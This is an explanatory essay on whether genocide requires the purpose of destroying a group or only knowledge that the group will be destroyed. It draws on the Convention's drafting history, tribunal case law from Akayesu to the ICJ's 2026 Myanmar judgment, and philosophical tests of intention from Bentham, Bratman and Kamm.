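# Genocidal intent and projects that foresee, but do not seek, the end of humanity

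## What the law of genocide requires, and the kinds of intention

Genocide is the crime of killing members of a national, ethnical, racial or religious group, or harming them in certain other ways, with intent to destroy the group. Courts can often establish who the victims were and what happened to them. Intent is harder to prove, partly because it cannot be observed directly and partly because "intent" has more than one meaning in criminal law. Under some of those meanings, people intend outcomes they would much rather avoid. Can someone therefore commit genocide by causing the destruction of a group when they foresee it but do not want it? For example, the director of a mine might let poison run into the only river that a small ethnic group drinks from. The director knows that the whole group will die and regrets it, but wants only the ore.

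Courts would probably find the director not guilty of genocide, because they require that the perpetrator seek the group's destruction as an end or a means (the purpose reading). Some scholars disagree. Greenawalt (1999), in *Rethinking Genocidal Intent*, argued that in defined situations, committing the acts while understanding their destructive consequences should be enough (the knowledge reading).

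Genocide is a fairly new crime. The lawyer Raphael Lemkin developed the concept to prosecute Nazis at Nuremberg, but crimes against humanity, a category built around atrocities against individuals, prevailed there instead (Martin 2026, *The Meaning of Genocide (Part I)*). The United Nations General Assembly unanimously adopted the Genocide Convention on 9 December 1948. The treaty was mostly symbolic for decades, and no international court convicted anyone of genocide until the UN tribunal for Rwanda (ICTR) did so in the late 1990s.

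### The definition, part by part

Article II of the Convention lists five acts:

- killing members of the group;
- causing them serious bodily or mental harm;
- deliberately inflicting living conditions calculated to destroy the group physically, in whole or in part;
- imposing measures meant to prevent births within the group;
- forcibly transferring its children to another group.

Any of these acts is genocide if the perpetrator does it "with intent to destroy, in whole or in part," one of the four kinds of group "as such", meaning as a group. Only the first act on the list involves a death, so genocide is possible in principle without any killing. The statutes of the ICTR and the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY) copied the definition word for word, and Article 6 of the Rome Statute, which founded the International Criminal Court (ICC), repeats it. The list of protected groups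 is closed and does not include political groups. Some writers have argued that customary law covers them anyway, but Greenawalt notes that few have accepted the idea.

Genocide requires two kinds of intent. General intent is the ordinary mental element of the underlying act. If the act is killing, for example, the perpetrator must mean to kill the victim and know that the victim belongs to the group. Specific intent, or *dolus specialis*, is the additional intent to destroy the group.

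Just Security's *Genocide and Intent to Kill Revisited* argues, from the case law of the ICTY and the Cambodian war crimes court, that general intent to kill covers three states of mind: aiming to kill, being aware that death will follow in the ordinary course of events, and consciously disregarding a serious risk of death in a way that shows extreme indifference to life. Soldiers who shell a town without caring whether they hit barracks or houses can have this intent even if they aim at nobody in particular. Negligence and accident do not count. The mine director, who knows that the people downstream will die, has general intent to kill them.

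Genocide requires more than intent to commit the underlying act, such as killing. The International Law Commission, the UN body that codifies international law, wrote in 1996 that awareness of the probable consequences for the immediate victims does not suffice, and that the crime requires "a specific intent with respect to the overall consequences of the prohibited act". In war, a commander who shells an arms depot might take every feasible precaution and still be virtually certain that a family living next door will die. Judge Donoghue of the International Court of Justice (ICJ), which decides disputes between states, took the view in 2015 that deaths from an attack on a purely military target can still be intentional killings. Just Security concludes from this that such a commander would have general intent to kill but no intent to destroy any group.

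The majority in the 2015 case between Croatia and Serbia wrote that attacks aimed exclusively at military targets fall outside "killing" if the attackers did not cause the civilian deaths deliberately. Just Security reads the remark as describing only shells that missed. Marko Milanovic reports in *Did the Court Change its Approach to Defining or Proving Genocidal Intent* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) that the ICJ, in its 2026 judgment on Myanmar, affirmed that a killing can count under Article II even if it is lawful under the laws of war. The definition therefore has to exclude ordinary warfare mainly through the requirement of specific intent.

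The International Court of Justice's judgment in *The Gambia v. Myanmar* (2026) follows the same structure. The judges first asked whether the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority in the west of the country, are a protected group. They then examined four of the five acts one at a time, in 62 paragraphs, before turning to genocidal intent, which they discussed in 96. They found conclusive proof of three of the four acts The Gambia had alleged, but not of the fourth, measures to prevent births.

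Courts give "destroy" a settled, narrow meaning. Deen-Racsmány (2026), in *The Gambia v. Myanmar and the Nature of Genocidal “Intent to Destroy”*, notes that both sides in the Myanmar hearings accepted the dominant interpretation, which requires the perpetrator to seek the group's physical or biological destruction. Scattering a people or suppressing its language does not destroy it in this sense. In its earlier Bosnian case, the ICJ explained specific intent as acting "with a view to the destruction of the group", a phrase Schabas quotes in *Genocide and the International Court of Justice*.

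### A complete crime, a surviving group

Article II does not require that the group actually perish. Ambos (2009), in *What does ‘intent to destroy’ in genocide mean?*, calls the specific intent "ulterior" because it extends beyond what the perpetrator has to accomplish. The example is a white racist who means to destroy the black population of a large city but, acting alone, can kill only a few people. A single killing with that intent is enough for genocide. In 2009, a pre-trial chamber of the ICC applied a stricter test when it considered an arrest warrant for Omar al-Bashir, then the president of Sudan. It said the conduct must present "a concrete threat to the existence of the targeted group", which a lone killer would rarely manage. Even under this test, the group need not be destroyed.

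The Rohingya, too, still exist, but the judges in the Myanmar case found by nine votes to six that the army's "clearance operations" of 2017 were genocide, because Myanmar's forces had acted with intent to destroy a substantial part of the country's Rohingya population. *The Rohingya genocide ruling, explained*, an unofficial guide to the judgment, gives the court's figures for the operations: at least 10,000 people dead, more than 700,000 refugees in Bangladesh, and some 392 villages wholly or partly destroyed.

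A whole people can also be destroyed without genocide, for example by a disease that traders unknowingly carry in. Deliberate mass killing without the specific intent is a different crime, typically extermination or persecution, both of which are crimes against humanity. In Ambos's view, the ulterior intent distinguishes genocide from these crimes and accounts for its particular gravity.

### Who can be responsible

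The mine director holds no public office and commands no troops, but neither fact is a defence to a charge of genocide. Article IV of the Convention makes rulers, public officials and "private individuals" liable to punishment, and Greenawalt stresses that it does not require state action. Genocide can also be committed in peacetime.

Individuals can be tried in international or national criminal courts. The ICTY and ICTR tried people for the atrocities in the former Yugoslavia and Rwanda, and a Bosnian court has heard genocide charges over Srebrenica. The ICC can try individuals where it has jurisdiction. The ICC's Rome Statute allows no exemption for heads of state or members of a government. It covers only human beings, so a prosecutor could bring the director of a mining company before the ICC, but not the company itself.

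The ICJ rules on the responsibility of states and cannot convict or imprison anyone. It can declare that a state has broken the Convention and order it to make amends. Myanmar is the first state that the ICJ has held to have committed genocide, according to AFP's *ICJ condemns Myanmar for the genocide of the Rohingya* (2026). To make amends, Myanmar must investigate suspects and, where warranted, prosecute them, let displaced Rohingya return safely, and give back their property or pay for it. Individuals can also be held responsible, and the Rome Statute expressly states that its rules on individual guilt do not affect the responsibility of states.

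### From purpose down to negligence

Criminal lawyers outside international law have long distinguished between the attitudes a person can have toward a harmful result. For example, a householder might dig out an old hedge in May and kill the blackbird chicks nesting in it. If the victims had been people, her guilt would depend on her state of mind when she started digging.

The tidiest set of definitions comes from the *Model Penal Code*, which the American Law Institute published in 1962 as a template for state legislatures. It replaces old words such as "maliciously", which have no fixed meaning, with purposely, knowingly, recklessly and negligently. Open Casebook's *MPC culpability definitions* ranks these four terms from most to least culpable. Meeting a higher standard also meets the ones below it, so proof of purpose is enough where a statute requires only recklessness.

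Suppose a householder digs out her hedge to get rid of the birds that wake her at four every morning. She acts purposely because getting rid of the birds is her "conscious object", however likely she was to succeed. Her purpose usually counts even if it was conditional, for example if she had resolved to dig only if the birds were still there on Saturday. Civil-law countries call this state of mind *dolus directus* of the first degree.

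Now suppose she is fond of the birds and only wants more light in the kitchen. She knows the chicks cannot survive without the nest, and she digs anyway, feeling bad about it. This is oblique intention, in which a person does not aim at a result but knows that it is practically certain to follow. Under the Code she acts knowingly. The D.C. Criminal Code Reform Commission's *Recommendations for Chapter 2 of the Revised Criminal Code* gives another example, in which a children's rights advocate blows up a factory that relies on child labour, practically certain that the night guard will die but preferring that he live.

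Oblique intention goes by many names. *Translating Intent and the Concept of Desire in International Criminal Law* (Off, 2023) lists "indirect intent", "*dolus directus* of the second degree", "*dolus indirectus*" and "knowledge". English judges have had trouble deciding what it is. In *Woollin*, the House of Lords extended intention to results that the defendant foresaw as virtually certain, but *Jogee* later treated such foresight as evidence from which a jury may infer intention, not as intention itself.

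Now suppose the householder has only heard some cheeping. She thinks there may be a nest, doesn't look, and starts to dig. The Code calls her reckless if she "consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk" and if doing so is a gross departure from how a law-abiding person would behave. The nearest civil-law idea is *dolus eventualis*, which means foreseeing a result as possible and accepting it. The two overlap but are not the same. German law, as Off explains, has no category of recklessness and treats *dolus eventualis* as a kind of intent, one that requires the person to approve of the possible outcome or at least reconcile herself to it. If the householder hears the cheeping but convinces herself that it comes from next door, she has taken a conscious risk, but it is hard to say that she has accepted any deaths. The label can matter a great deal, since *dolus eventualis*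 is enough for murder in South Africa but not in France.

Or it may never occur to her that birds nest in May. Under the Code, she is negligent if she should have been aware of the risk and her failure to notice it was a gross departure from reasonable care. If she searched the hedge properly and missed a nest that nobody could have found, the harm was an accident.

### Two meanings of "with intent"

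Legal systems disagree about the kitchen light example. The Model Penal Code provides that "with intent" means purposely, so a householder who merely knows that the chicks will die does not act with intent to kill them. Article 30 of the Rome Statute, the general rule on mental elements for crimes before the ICC, leads to the opposite result. It requires "intent and knowledge". A person intends conduct by meaning to engage in it, and intends a consequence either by aiming to bring it about or by knowing that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events". Knowledge covers that same awareness of a consequence, as well as awareness that a circumstance exists.

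Under Article 30, the householder who wanted light intended the deaths, but the one who heard cheeping probably did not, because the article requires awareness that a consequence "will occur", not just that it "may occur".

The Genocide Convention does not define the phrase "with intent to destroy". The mine director is innocent of genocide if "intent" has the Code's meaning, but may well be guilty if it has the meaning in Article 30. The courts have read the phrase as requiring purpose, which agrees with the Code. Article 30 applies only "unless otherwise provided", and scholars dispute whether the definition of genocide provides otherwise. National law does not settle the question. Off finds that most systems distinguish wanting a result from knowing that it will come, and that several require the former for particular serious crimes. German courts require it for certain crimes of ulterior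 intent, the category in which Ambos places genocide, although Ambos argues that knowledge should be enough for low-level perpetrators of genocide.

### Motive

A motive is the reason a person wants a result, and it is easily confused with what she intends. A householder who digs out a hedge to get rid of the birds may want a night's sleep, or she may have a buyer for the house who can't stand birdsong. In both cases her purpose is to get rid of the birds.

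The ICTY had to distinguish motive from intent in the case of Goran Jelisić, who had carried out executions during the Bosnian war. The trial judges acquitted him of genocide. They thought he had killed arbitrarily, out of a disturbed personality, and wrote that the specific intent had not "motivated" him. As Ambos recounts, the appeal judges corrected this reasoning. A personal motive, such as money or political advantage, does not exclude specific intent, and neither does a disturbed personality or some randomness in the choice of victims.

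A militia leader who exterminates a people to get at the ore beneath their villages therefore commits genocide, even if he bears them no hatred. The mine director wants the same ore, so their motives do not distinguish them. On the purpose reading, they differ because the militia leader set out to destroy the people and the director did not.

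## Why courts require that destruction be sought

The Convention's definition of genocide contains neither "purpose" nor "seek". Judges read these words into it half a century later, in the first international genocide trials, and gave surprisingly few reasons. Both sides of the debate cite the drafting record, but it is inconclusive.

### What the drafters voted for

Greenawalt has traced the argument through the UN's minutes. In December 1946, the General Assembly condemned genocide in a resolution that did not mention the perpetrator's state of mind. The UN Secretariat then prepared a draft treaty, with Lemkin as one of its three outside experts. The June 1947 draft defined genocide as a criminal act against a group with the "purpose" of destroying all or part of it, or of stopping it from surviving or developing. The Secretariat warned that the idea of genocide might expand indefinitely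 unless states kept rigidly to a strict definition.

Under that draft, the mine director would clearly be innocent of genocide. But in the spring of 1948 a committee of seven states replaced "purpose" with "intent". It also required that the destruction be "on grounds of" the members' race, nationality, religion or political opinion. The American chairman, Maktos, had opposed listing reasons because a government could always claim a different one. For instance, it might eliminate a political group on economic grounds. The French delegate, Ordonneau, replied that if destruction for any reason counted, the committee would contradict its decision that intention was paramount. Ordonneau, like others, was treating intent and motive as the same thing.

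The General Assembly's legal committee reopened the question that autumn. Venezuela proposed replacing the list of motives with the words "as such", arguing that a list would be "a powerful weapon in the hands of the guilty". Reid, the delegate of New Zealand, objected that modern war was total and that bombing might destroy whole groups. If the Convention did not list motives, he said, people might call such bombing genocide. His worry makes sense only if he thought that "intent to destroy" could cover people who wipe out a group while aiming at something else.

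Other delegates disagreed about what they were voting on. France and Haiti supported the Venezuelan wording after hearing that "as such" still implied a motive. Brazil supported it because it left motives out. The Greek delegate said interpretation "must be left to those who would have to apply" the text, and the committee adopted the wording by 27 votes to 22, with two abstentions. Afterwards Uruguay's delegate complained that the vote had produced three interpretations. Some states thought they had kept a reference to motives, others that they had dropped motives and kept intent, and others, including his own, that they had shifted the emphasis to a "special intent to destroy a group", whatever the motive. He asked for a working group to resolve the disagreement, but the committee refused.

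Supporters of the purpose reading can cite the Secretariat's draft and the Uruguayan statement. They can also cite the committee's decision to strike out the word "deliberate", which an earlier draft had used to describe the acts. The ICTY explained in its 1999 trial judgment on Goran Jelisić that the drafters had found premeditation superfluous because the text already required a special intention. Supporters of the knowledge reading can answer that the first draft included the word "purpose" and the last did not, and that New Zealand's delegate evidently did not think "intent" meant the same as "purpose".

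Greenawalt concedes that the drafting history does not clearly support his own knowledge reading. He thinks it does not clearly support the purpose reading either, because the delegates never discussed at length what "intent" meant. That seems right, since most of their dispute was about motive, and a person can have a purpose without having any of the listed motives.

### From Akayesu to Krstić

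In 1996, the International Law Commission took the position that a perpetrator must seek the group's destruction. In its commentary on a draft code of international crimes, the commission wrote that the perpetrator must act against a victim "as an incremental step in the overall objective of destroying the group", and the mine director has no such objective. The sentence quoted earlier, in which the commission said that awareness of probable consequences is not enough, concerns the immediate victims, so by itself it does not exclude a person who knows what will happen to the whole group.

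The commission applied a less strict test of intent to people who follow orders. If a soldier receives orders to kill people because they belong to a group, the commission presumes in its commentary that he knows what his superiors intend, and he cannot escape responsibility by "ignoring the obvious". Greenawalt points out that this conflicts with the requirement that destruction be the killer's objective, unless the commission was thinking of soldiers as accomplices.

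Two years later, judges applied the definition after a full trial for the first time. Jean-Paul Akayesu was the *bourgmestre*, roughly the mayor, of the Rwandan commune of Taba. According to the indictment, at least 2,000 Tutsis were killed there between 7 April and the end of June 1994, and he did not try to stop the killings. It also accused him of ordering the deaths of eight detained men and five schoolteachers. The judges found him guilty of genocide and sentenced him to life in prison. He had publicly called for the extermination of the Tutsi, which made his aims clear to the judges.

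The purpose reading originates in the case law with the ICTR's judgment in *The Prosecutor v. Jean-Paul Akayesu* (1998). The judges wrote that genocide requires a special intent, which "demands that the perpetrator clearly seeks to produce the act charged". They justified this by saying that special intent is a well-known concept in continental European legal systems, which explains where they found the idea but not why the Convention should contain it. The wording is also loose, since the "act charged" might be a single killing rather than the destruction of a group. Ambos reports that later judges at the same tribunal largely followed the formula but added that the perpetrator must aim to destroy a protected group.

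One passage in *Akayesu* conflicts with the requirement that destruction be sought. After saying that an offender is culpable only if he acted with "clear intent to destroy" a group, the judges added that he is culpable because he "knew or should have known" that his act would destroy it. Taken literally, "should have known" would make a person guilty of genocide through negligence, which even the knowledge reading would not do. Greenawalt suspects that the judges had mixed in a separate rule from the tribunal's statute, which makes superiors responsible for crimes that they had reason to know their subordinates were committing. His explanation is plausible, and the passage is weak support for lowering the standard, because the judges had just required clear intent.

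The judges were less strict about how intent could be proved. They wrote that intent is "difficult, even impossible, to determine" without a confession, so a court may infer it from the scale of the atrocities, the systematic choice of victims from one group, and even crimes that other people committed against the same group. Greenawalt objects that this comes close to presuming a purpose in anyone who takes part in a genocidal campaign.

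Prosecutors at the ICTY asked for a lower standard of intent in the case against Jelisić, who had killed detainees at the Luka camp in the Bosnian town of Brčko in May 1992. He pleaded guilty to 31 counts of war crimes and crimes against humanity, but not to genocide. Before the trial, the prosecutor argued that it was enough for Jelisić to know that his acts would "inevitably, or even only probably" destroy the group, even if he did not seek its destruction.

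The trial judges answered by citing *Akayesu*, which treated people who knowingly contribute to a group's destruction without sharing the goal as accomplices at most. They were strict for two other reasons. They said they would apply only elements of genocide that were beyond doubt part of customary international law, so that nobody would be punished under a rule that did not exist at the time of the act. They also wanted to keep genocide separate from persecution. A persecutor, they wrote, also chooses victims because of the community they belong to, but does not necessarily seek to destroy it.

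On appeal, the prosecution refined its proposal. It argued that a defendant has the necessary intent if any of these is true:

- he consciously desired his acts to destroy the group, in whole or in part;
- he knew that his acts were destroying it;
- he was helping others, knew that his acts formed part of an ongoing genocide, and knew that their likely consequence would be to destroy the group.

The mine director would be guilty under the second of these. The ICTY's appeal judges held instead that specific intent requires that the perpetrator "seeks to achieve" the group's destruction, and other courts have cited that sentence ever since. Their judgment is the leading authority for the purpose reading, but it does not explain what is wrong with the knowledge standard. The judges rejected the prosecution's complaint because they thought the prosecution had misunderstood the trial judgment.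 The prosecution thought the trial judges had used *dolus specialis* to mean an especially strong desire, while the appeal judges thought they had used it only as another name for the intent to destroy a group.

The result also did not depend on the rule. Witnesses said that Jelisić called himself the "Serbian Adolf", told detainees that 70% of them were to be killed, and talked of ridding the world of Muslims. The appeal judges held that the trial judges had been wrong to find this evidence insufficient, but decided that a new trial would not be in the interests of justice (Tournaye, 2008, *Genocidal Intent Before the ICTY*). Jelisić was never convicted of genocide, but he received a 40-year sentence for other crimes.

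One month after the appeal, trial judges at the same tribunal decided the case against Radislav Krstić, a Bosnian Serb general charged over the killing of the Bosnian Muslim men of Srebrenica in 1995. Several scholars had argued that acts could be genocide if the group's destruction was their foreseeable or probable consequence. The judges declined to adopt that view and held that genocide covers only acts "committed with the goal of destroying all or part of a group".

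Yet according to Ambos, the trial judges inferred that Krstić had this goal from his knowledge, which they thought undeniable, that the killings would be fatal to the Muslim community of Srebrenica. A person who knows that killing the men will destroy a community, and takes part anyway, often does want to destroy it. But the mine director has the same knowledge without the goal, so knowledge doesn't always prove the goal. The appeal judges later found that Krstić had only known of other people's genocidal intent, and reduced his conviction to aiding and abetting.

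In 2005, another ICTY trial chamber considered a state of mind like the mine director's in the case of two Bosnian Serb officers, Vidoje Blagojević and Dragan Jokić. The judges wrote that destruction must be the aim of the crime, and that it is not enough that the perpetrator knew destruction was likely or even inevitable.

### Darfur

The purpose reading had political consequences in Sudan. In the Darfur region, government forces and allied militias attacked Fur, Masalit and Zaghawa villages. Travis's *Ethnic Cleansing and Genocidal Intent* reports that up to 300,000 members of the targeted groups died from causes related to the violence of 2004 to 2008. In January 2005 a UN commission of inquiry reported that the attacks and forced displacement did not amount to a state policy of genocide.

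To find genocidal intent, the commission required that the perpetrator had "consciously desired" his acts to destroy the group and had known that they would. It found evidence against such intent, including that the attackers had killed selectively and had held survivors in camps where aid agencies could reach them. The commission concluded that the plan was to drive people from their homes, mainly to fight an insurgency.

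A knowledge standard would probably not have changed the result on those facts. If the attackers left many people alive and let them receive food and medicine, it is hard to say that they knew the group would be destroyed, let alone wanted it. The commission's critics have often attacked a different part of its reasoning. Travis, for example, argues that international courts have since adopted a broader idea of what it means to "destroy" a group, which can include leaving it without a viable homeland.

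In 2008 the ICC's prosecutor requested an arrest warrant for Omar al-Bashir that included genocide. In March 2009 a majority of the pre-trial chamber left genocide out, because an intent to destroy was not the only reasonable conclusion from the evidence. Judge Ušacka dissented. In February 2010 the appeal judges reversed the decision and sent the question back, because the chamber had used the wrong standard of proof. A later warrant included genocide.

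Neither step settled what "intent" means. The reversal concerned how much proof a warrant needs, not what the prosecutor must prove. In 2009 the pre-trial judges followed the traditional view but mentioned the knowledge reading in a footnote. They said it would matter only for low-level and mid-level perpetrators, and so not for the ICC, which pursues leaders. That left open whether knowledge might be enough for a foot soldier. The judges also assumed that leaders who know they are destroying a group want to destroy it. This is reasonable for a president who runs a campaign of massacres, but not for the mine director, who makes all the decisions and wants only the ore.

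### Are the reasons good enough?

The judges' own explanations are thin, but there are at least four arguments that they could have used more fully.

The ordinary meaning of "intent" suggests that destruction must be sought. Few people would say that the householder who dug out the hedge to get more light in her kitchen did so "with intent to" kill the chicks. Oliver Wendell Holmes made the same point in 1919, dissenting in a US Supreme Court case about leaflets that urged munitions workers to stop work. The defendants wanted to help the Russian Revolution, but the majority held them responsible for the natural consequence of their act, which was to hinder America's war against Germany. Holmes wrote that, "when words are used exactly", a person intends a consequence only if it is the aim of the act. But he also admitted that lawyers commonly use "intent" to mean only knowing that the consequence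 will follow, and the lawyers who wrote the Genocide Convention may have used it that way.

The French and Spanish versions of the definition slightly support the purpose reading. Ambos thinks they suggest purpose at first sight, while the English version is ambiguous. He also thinks the terms "special intent" and "specific intent" have misled the courts that use them. The Convention uses neither term. Even if it did, "special" might mean only that the intent to destroy is required in addition to the intent to kill, not that it must be particularly strong.

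Some national legislatures have removed the ambiguity, but in different ways. The United States' genocide statute, 18 U.S.C. § 1091, requires a "specific intent to destroy" the group, and the Senate attached the same interpretation when it consented to ratifying the Convention. In American criminal law, "specific intent" usually refers to a person's actual aim, as when a burglar breaks in to steal. Britain's International Criminal Court Act 2001 gives intention, for genocide as for other crimes, the broad meaning it has in Article 30 of the Rome Statute. The mine director might therefore be guilty under the British statute and innocent under the American one. Because the two laws differ, they are poor evidence that the treaty has a plain meaning, although each is good evidence of how one country understands the crime.

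Strict construction is a better argument. Under this principle, the defendant gets the benefit of the doubt if a criminal law remains ambiguous after a court has tried every normal method of interpreting it. Tournaye collects several judgments in which the ICTY and ICTR accepted the principle. The more convincingly scholars such as Greenawalt show that the text and drafting history are inconclusive, the stronger the case for acquitting someone who lacked the purpose of destroying the group. Their best reply is that the principle does not apply if the aims of the Convention or the general principles of criminal law clearly show that knowledge is enough, because then no ambiguity remains.

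Another argument for requiring purpose is the gravity of the label. The Secretariat feared in 1947 that a loose definition would make "genocide" a word for every atrocity, and the judges in the Krstić appeal later said that proof of specific intent guards against convicting people lightly. A narrow definition need not let murderers go free, as Jelisić's 40-year sentence shows. But killing with purpose is not obviously graver than killing with knowledge. On the purpose reading, Ambos's white racist commits genocide even if he manages to kill only a few people, while the mine director who knowingly kills an entire people does not. Someone might still think the racist deserves the worse label because he attacks the group's right to exist and the director merely disregards it, but that moral position needs more defence than the tribunals have given it.

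The remaining argument is that requiring an intent to destroy separates genocide from crimes against humanity. The Supreme Court of Kosovo relied on this distinction in 2001 when it overturned a genocide conviction. The judges said that Serbian forces had murdered, raped and burned to make the Albanians leave, not to destroy them. Without some additional mental requirement, genocide would be indistinguishable from persecution and extermination. But requiring knowledge that the group will be destroyed would also separate them, because a persecutor need not know this, and the victims of extermination need not belong to any particular group. A knowledge standard would, however, make some additional cases genocide, including the mine director's.

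Of the four arguments, only strict construction gives a court a clear reason to prefer a purpose requirement when the other evidence is evenly balanced. It also depends more than the others on the court being a criminal court.

### A court that tries states

The ICJ cannot punish anybody, so it is not obvious that it should give states the benefit of the doubt that criminal defendants receive. Judge Gaja raised this in a separate opinion in the case between Croatia and Serbia. He thought it would seem logical for the definition of genocide to mean the same thing for states and individuals, but he saw two reasons for criminal courts to read it narrowly that do not apply to the ICJ: they must construe crimes strictly, and they can convict people of overlapping crimes that are easier to prove. A state suing under the Genocide Convention has no such alternative, because the Convention gives the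 ICJ no power to rule on crimes against humanity.

Deen-Racsmány developed the argument in February 2026, while the Myanmar case was pending. She accuses the ICJ of relying mechanically on the ICTY and ICTR. In her view, it should interpret the Convention as it would any other treaty, starting with the ordinary meaning of the words, their context, and the treaty's object and purpose. It would then turn to the drafting record, mostly to confirm a reading or resolve an ambiguity. She challenges the rule that "destroy" means physical or biological destruction, and does not argue that knowledge should replace purpose. But the same reasoning would allow the ICJ to reconsider what "intent" means. Myanmar had also urged the judges not to apply the tribunals' case law automatically, though it did not want a broader definition of genocide.

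Using her argument to lower the standard of intent faces two difficulties. First, Tournaye notes that the ICJ had already rejected a broad interpretation of intent in its 1996 advisory opinion on nuclear weapons, two years before *Akayesu*, so it did not simply inherit a narrow view from the tribunals. Judge Koroma dissented, arguing that the use of such weapons should count as genocide if the consequences could have been foreseen. Second, the ordinary methods of interpreting treaties do not all support a knowledge standard. The Convention's purpose of protecting groups supports one, since a group can be destroyed by people who did not want to destroy it, but the phrase "intent to destroy" seems to describe someone who is trying to destroy something.

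## Telling a means from a side effect

A government can set out to destroy a group without valuing the destruction for its own sake. Kamm (2025), in *Intention and Genocide*, imagines one that destroys an ethnic group only to win re-election. It may bear the group no ill will, but it intends the destruction, because that is how it plans to win. Greenawalt makes the same point about Hitler, who could not escape blame by arguing that he wanted "German purity" and destroyed the Jews merely as a means to it.

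This is why the purpose reading covers the militia leader but not the mine director. The deaths help the militia leader reach the ore, while the director's mine would run just as well if nobody lived on the river. A conviction for genocide can depend on this distinction, which is harder to draw than these two examples suggest.

### Bentham and double effect

The term "oblique intention" goes back to the English philosopher Jeremy Bentham. In *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789), he called a consequence directly intentional if the prospect of producing it was one of the causes that led the person to act, and obliquely intentional if the person expected it but that prospect did not lead them to act.

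Bentham's example was the death of King William II, whom Sir Walter Tyrrel shot on a stag hunt in 1100. If Tyrrel aimed at the stag but thought he might well hit the king, who was riding close to it, the king's death was obliquely intentional. It was directly intentional if he shot the king out of hatred, or to rob the body, even if he would have preferred to rob him without killing him. For oblique intention, Bentham required only that the result seem likely, whereas lawyers today usually require that it seem practically certain.

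Catholic moral theologians use a similar distinction to decide what people may do. Their doctrine of double effect, which they trace to Thomas Aquinas's discussion of self-defence, permits an act with a good and a bad effect on four conditions:

- the act is not wrong in itself;
- the agent aims only at the good effect;
- the bad effect is not the means to the good one;
- the good effect is important enough to justify the bad one.

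Philosophers often illustrate the doctrine with two bomber pilots. One kills civilians to break the enemy's morale. The other destroys a munitions factory, knowing that the bombing will kill just as many civilians next door. The first pilot acts wrongly whatever he achieves, while the second may act rightly if the factory matters enough.

The mine director meets double effect's conditions about aims and means but fails its test of proportion, since no amount of ore justifies the death of a people. He therefore has no moral defence under the doctrine. The purpose reading includes the doctrine's distinction between means and side effects but not its test of proportion, so people like him would have to be prosecuted for other crimes, such as extermination.

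### Bratman's three marks

The philosopher Michael Bratman looked for the difference between the two pilots in how they plan. In *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), he imagined the civilians as children in a school and described three features of the terror bomber's intention to kill them.

Killing the children is a problem the terror bomber has to solve, so he thinks about which bombs to use and when the school will be full. His intention also rules out plans that conflict with it. If he is considering a troop movement that would make the enemy evacuate the school, he has to drop either the movement or the bombing. Finally, he adjusts what he does to make sure the children die, for example by changing course if they move. The strategic bomber doesn't need to work out how to kill anyone, he can order the troop movement, and he still flies to the factory if the children leave.

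The mine director similarly does not calculate how much poison a villager can survive. If a charity offered to move the villagers to another valley, he would have no reason to object and might even pay for the trucks. The militia leader would turn the trucks back and send men after anyone who escaped.

These marks are useful to a court because they can leave evidence, such as orders, changes of plan and second attempts, and because they don't depend on whether the killer felt hatred or regret. But they may leave no evidence if the first attempt succeeds. If the militia leader also used poison, and it killed everyone within a week, his conduct might look the same as the director's.

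### Would the agent still have acted?

Another common method is the counterfactual test. Its simplest version is to ask whether the agent would still have acted if the group were going to survive. The director would still have dug his mine, but the militia leader would have had no reason to attack.

That version gives the wrong answer when someone has two aims. A general might bomb a barracks both to win a war and to wipe out the minority who live around it. He intends both results, even though he would bomb it for the military reason alone. Kamm therefore asks whether the group's survival would give the agent at least some reason not to act, or to switch to an act that did destroy the group. If so, he intends the destruction, even if his other reasons would have been enough for him to act.

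Kamm's version suggests what evidence to look for. An army might repeatedly reject attacks that were unlikely to harm an ethnic group and choose others that would destroy part of it, for no military advantage. Or the minutes of a meeting might record that someone opposed an attack because the group would probably survive, and that the others went ahead after being reminded that the group might not. Kamm thinks such a record could show that the destruction was intentional even though it was unlikely.

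Without records, it can be hard to tell genocidal intent from another discreditable motive. Kamm describes a leader who orders militarily useless bombing to prolong a war and stay in office. The lack of any military purpose doesn't prove genocidal intent, because the wish to keep power would also explain the bombing.

Kamm also finds a case in which the test wrongly implies an intention. Bombers plan to destroy a munitions factory, and civilians nearby will die. The local people would normally rebuild the factory at once, which would make the raid pointless, but grief for the dead will stop them. The bombers would therefore call off the raid if they learned that nobody would die. By the test, they intend the deaths, but Kamm thinks they act *because* people will die, not *in order that* people will die. Similarly, someone might decide to go on living because she will not be in pain, without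 living in order to avoid pain.

To separate the two, she asks what the bombers would do if they later learned that the civilians had survived. If they would not take even an easy, safe and undetectable step to kill them, they never intended the deaths. This resembles Bratman's third mark, and courts sometimes see something like it when soldiers go back to kill the survivors after taking a town. But it has the uncomfortable consequence that a government could go ahead with a plan only because a people will die, and rely on their deaths for its success, without intending to destroy them. Many judges would probably prefer the original test's answer.

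### Kamm's lazy soldiers

More broadly, Kamm questions whether intention should decide if there has been a crime at all. In her example, soldiers need to set off a bomb to defend their country against unjust attackers. The bomb will also kill civilians who make up a large part of an ethnic group, but she stipulates that these deaths are proportionate to the military gain. The soldiers are too lazy to set it off until they realise that it will destroy part of the group, which they want to do. They then set it off for that reason alone.

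The lazy soldiers satisfy the Convention's definition, but Kamm argues that their act is morally permissible and should not be a crime, because conscientious soldiers would have been justified in doing the same thing. People can still criticise the lazy soldiers for their reasons. She would revise the Convention so that it does not criminalise acts that other factors justify, whatever the agents' aims. Courts would then spend less effort on finding intent and more on judging whether the attack was necessary and proportionate. The army that switched to a more destructive plan for no military gain would still be in the wrong, because the extra deaths were unnecessary.

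Greenawalt takes the opposite view of a similar case, in which a commander picks otherwise legal bombing targets in order to destroy the group living there. He thinks the commander should arguably be liable for genocide. The ICJ's position in the Myanmar case is that a killing can count under Article II even if the laws of war allow it, so the lazy soldiers could still be convicted.

Kamm's example is persuasive about whether someone should set off the bomb, but less so about punishment, since a state might reasonably want to punish soldiers who have shown they will kill a people when they get an excuse. Her revision would also make little difference in most real cases. Neither the militia leader nor the mine director has any justification for the killing, so a court would still need to know what each intended. Kamm accepts that a bad intention may make an already wrong act more serious.

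### The trapped caver

All these tools require us to say what the agent was aiming at, and a defendant can describe his aim narrowly. The British philosopher Philippa Foot raised this problem in a 1967 article on abortion and double effect. A fat man leading a party of cavers gets stuck in the mouth of a cave, trapping the others behind him as floodwater rises. If they use a stick of dynamite to blast him out, can they claim that they intended only to blow him into small pieces, and that his death was a side effect?

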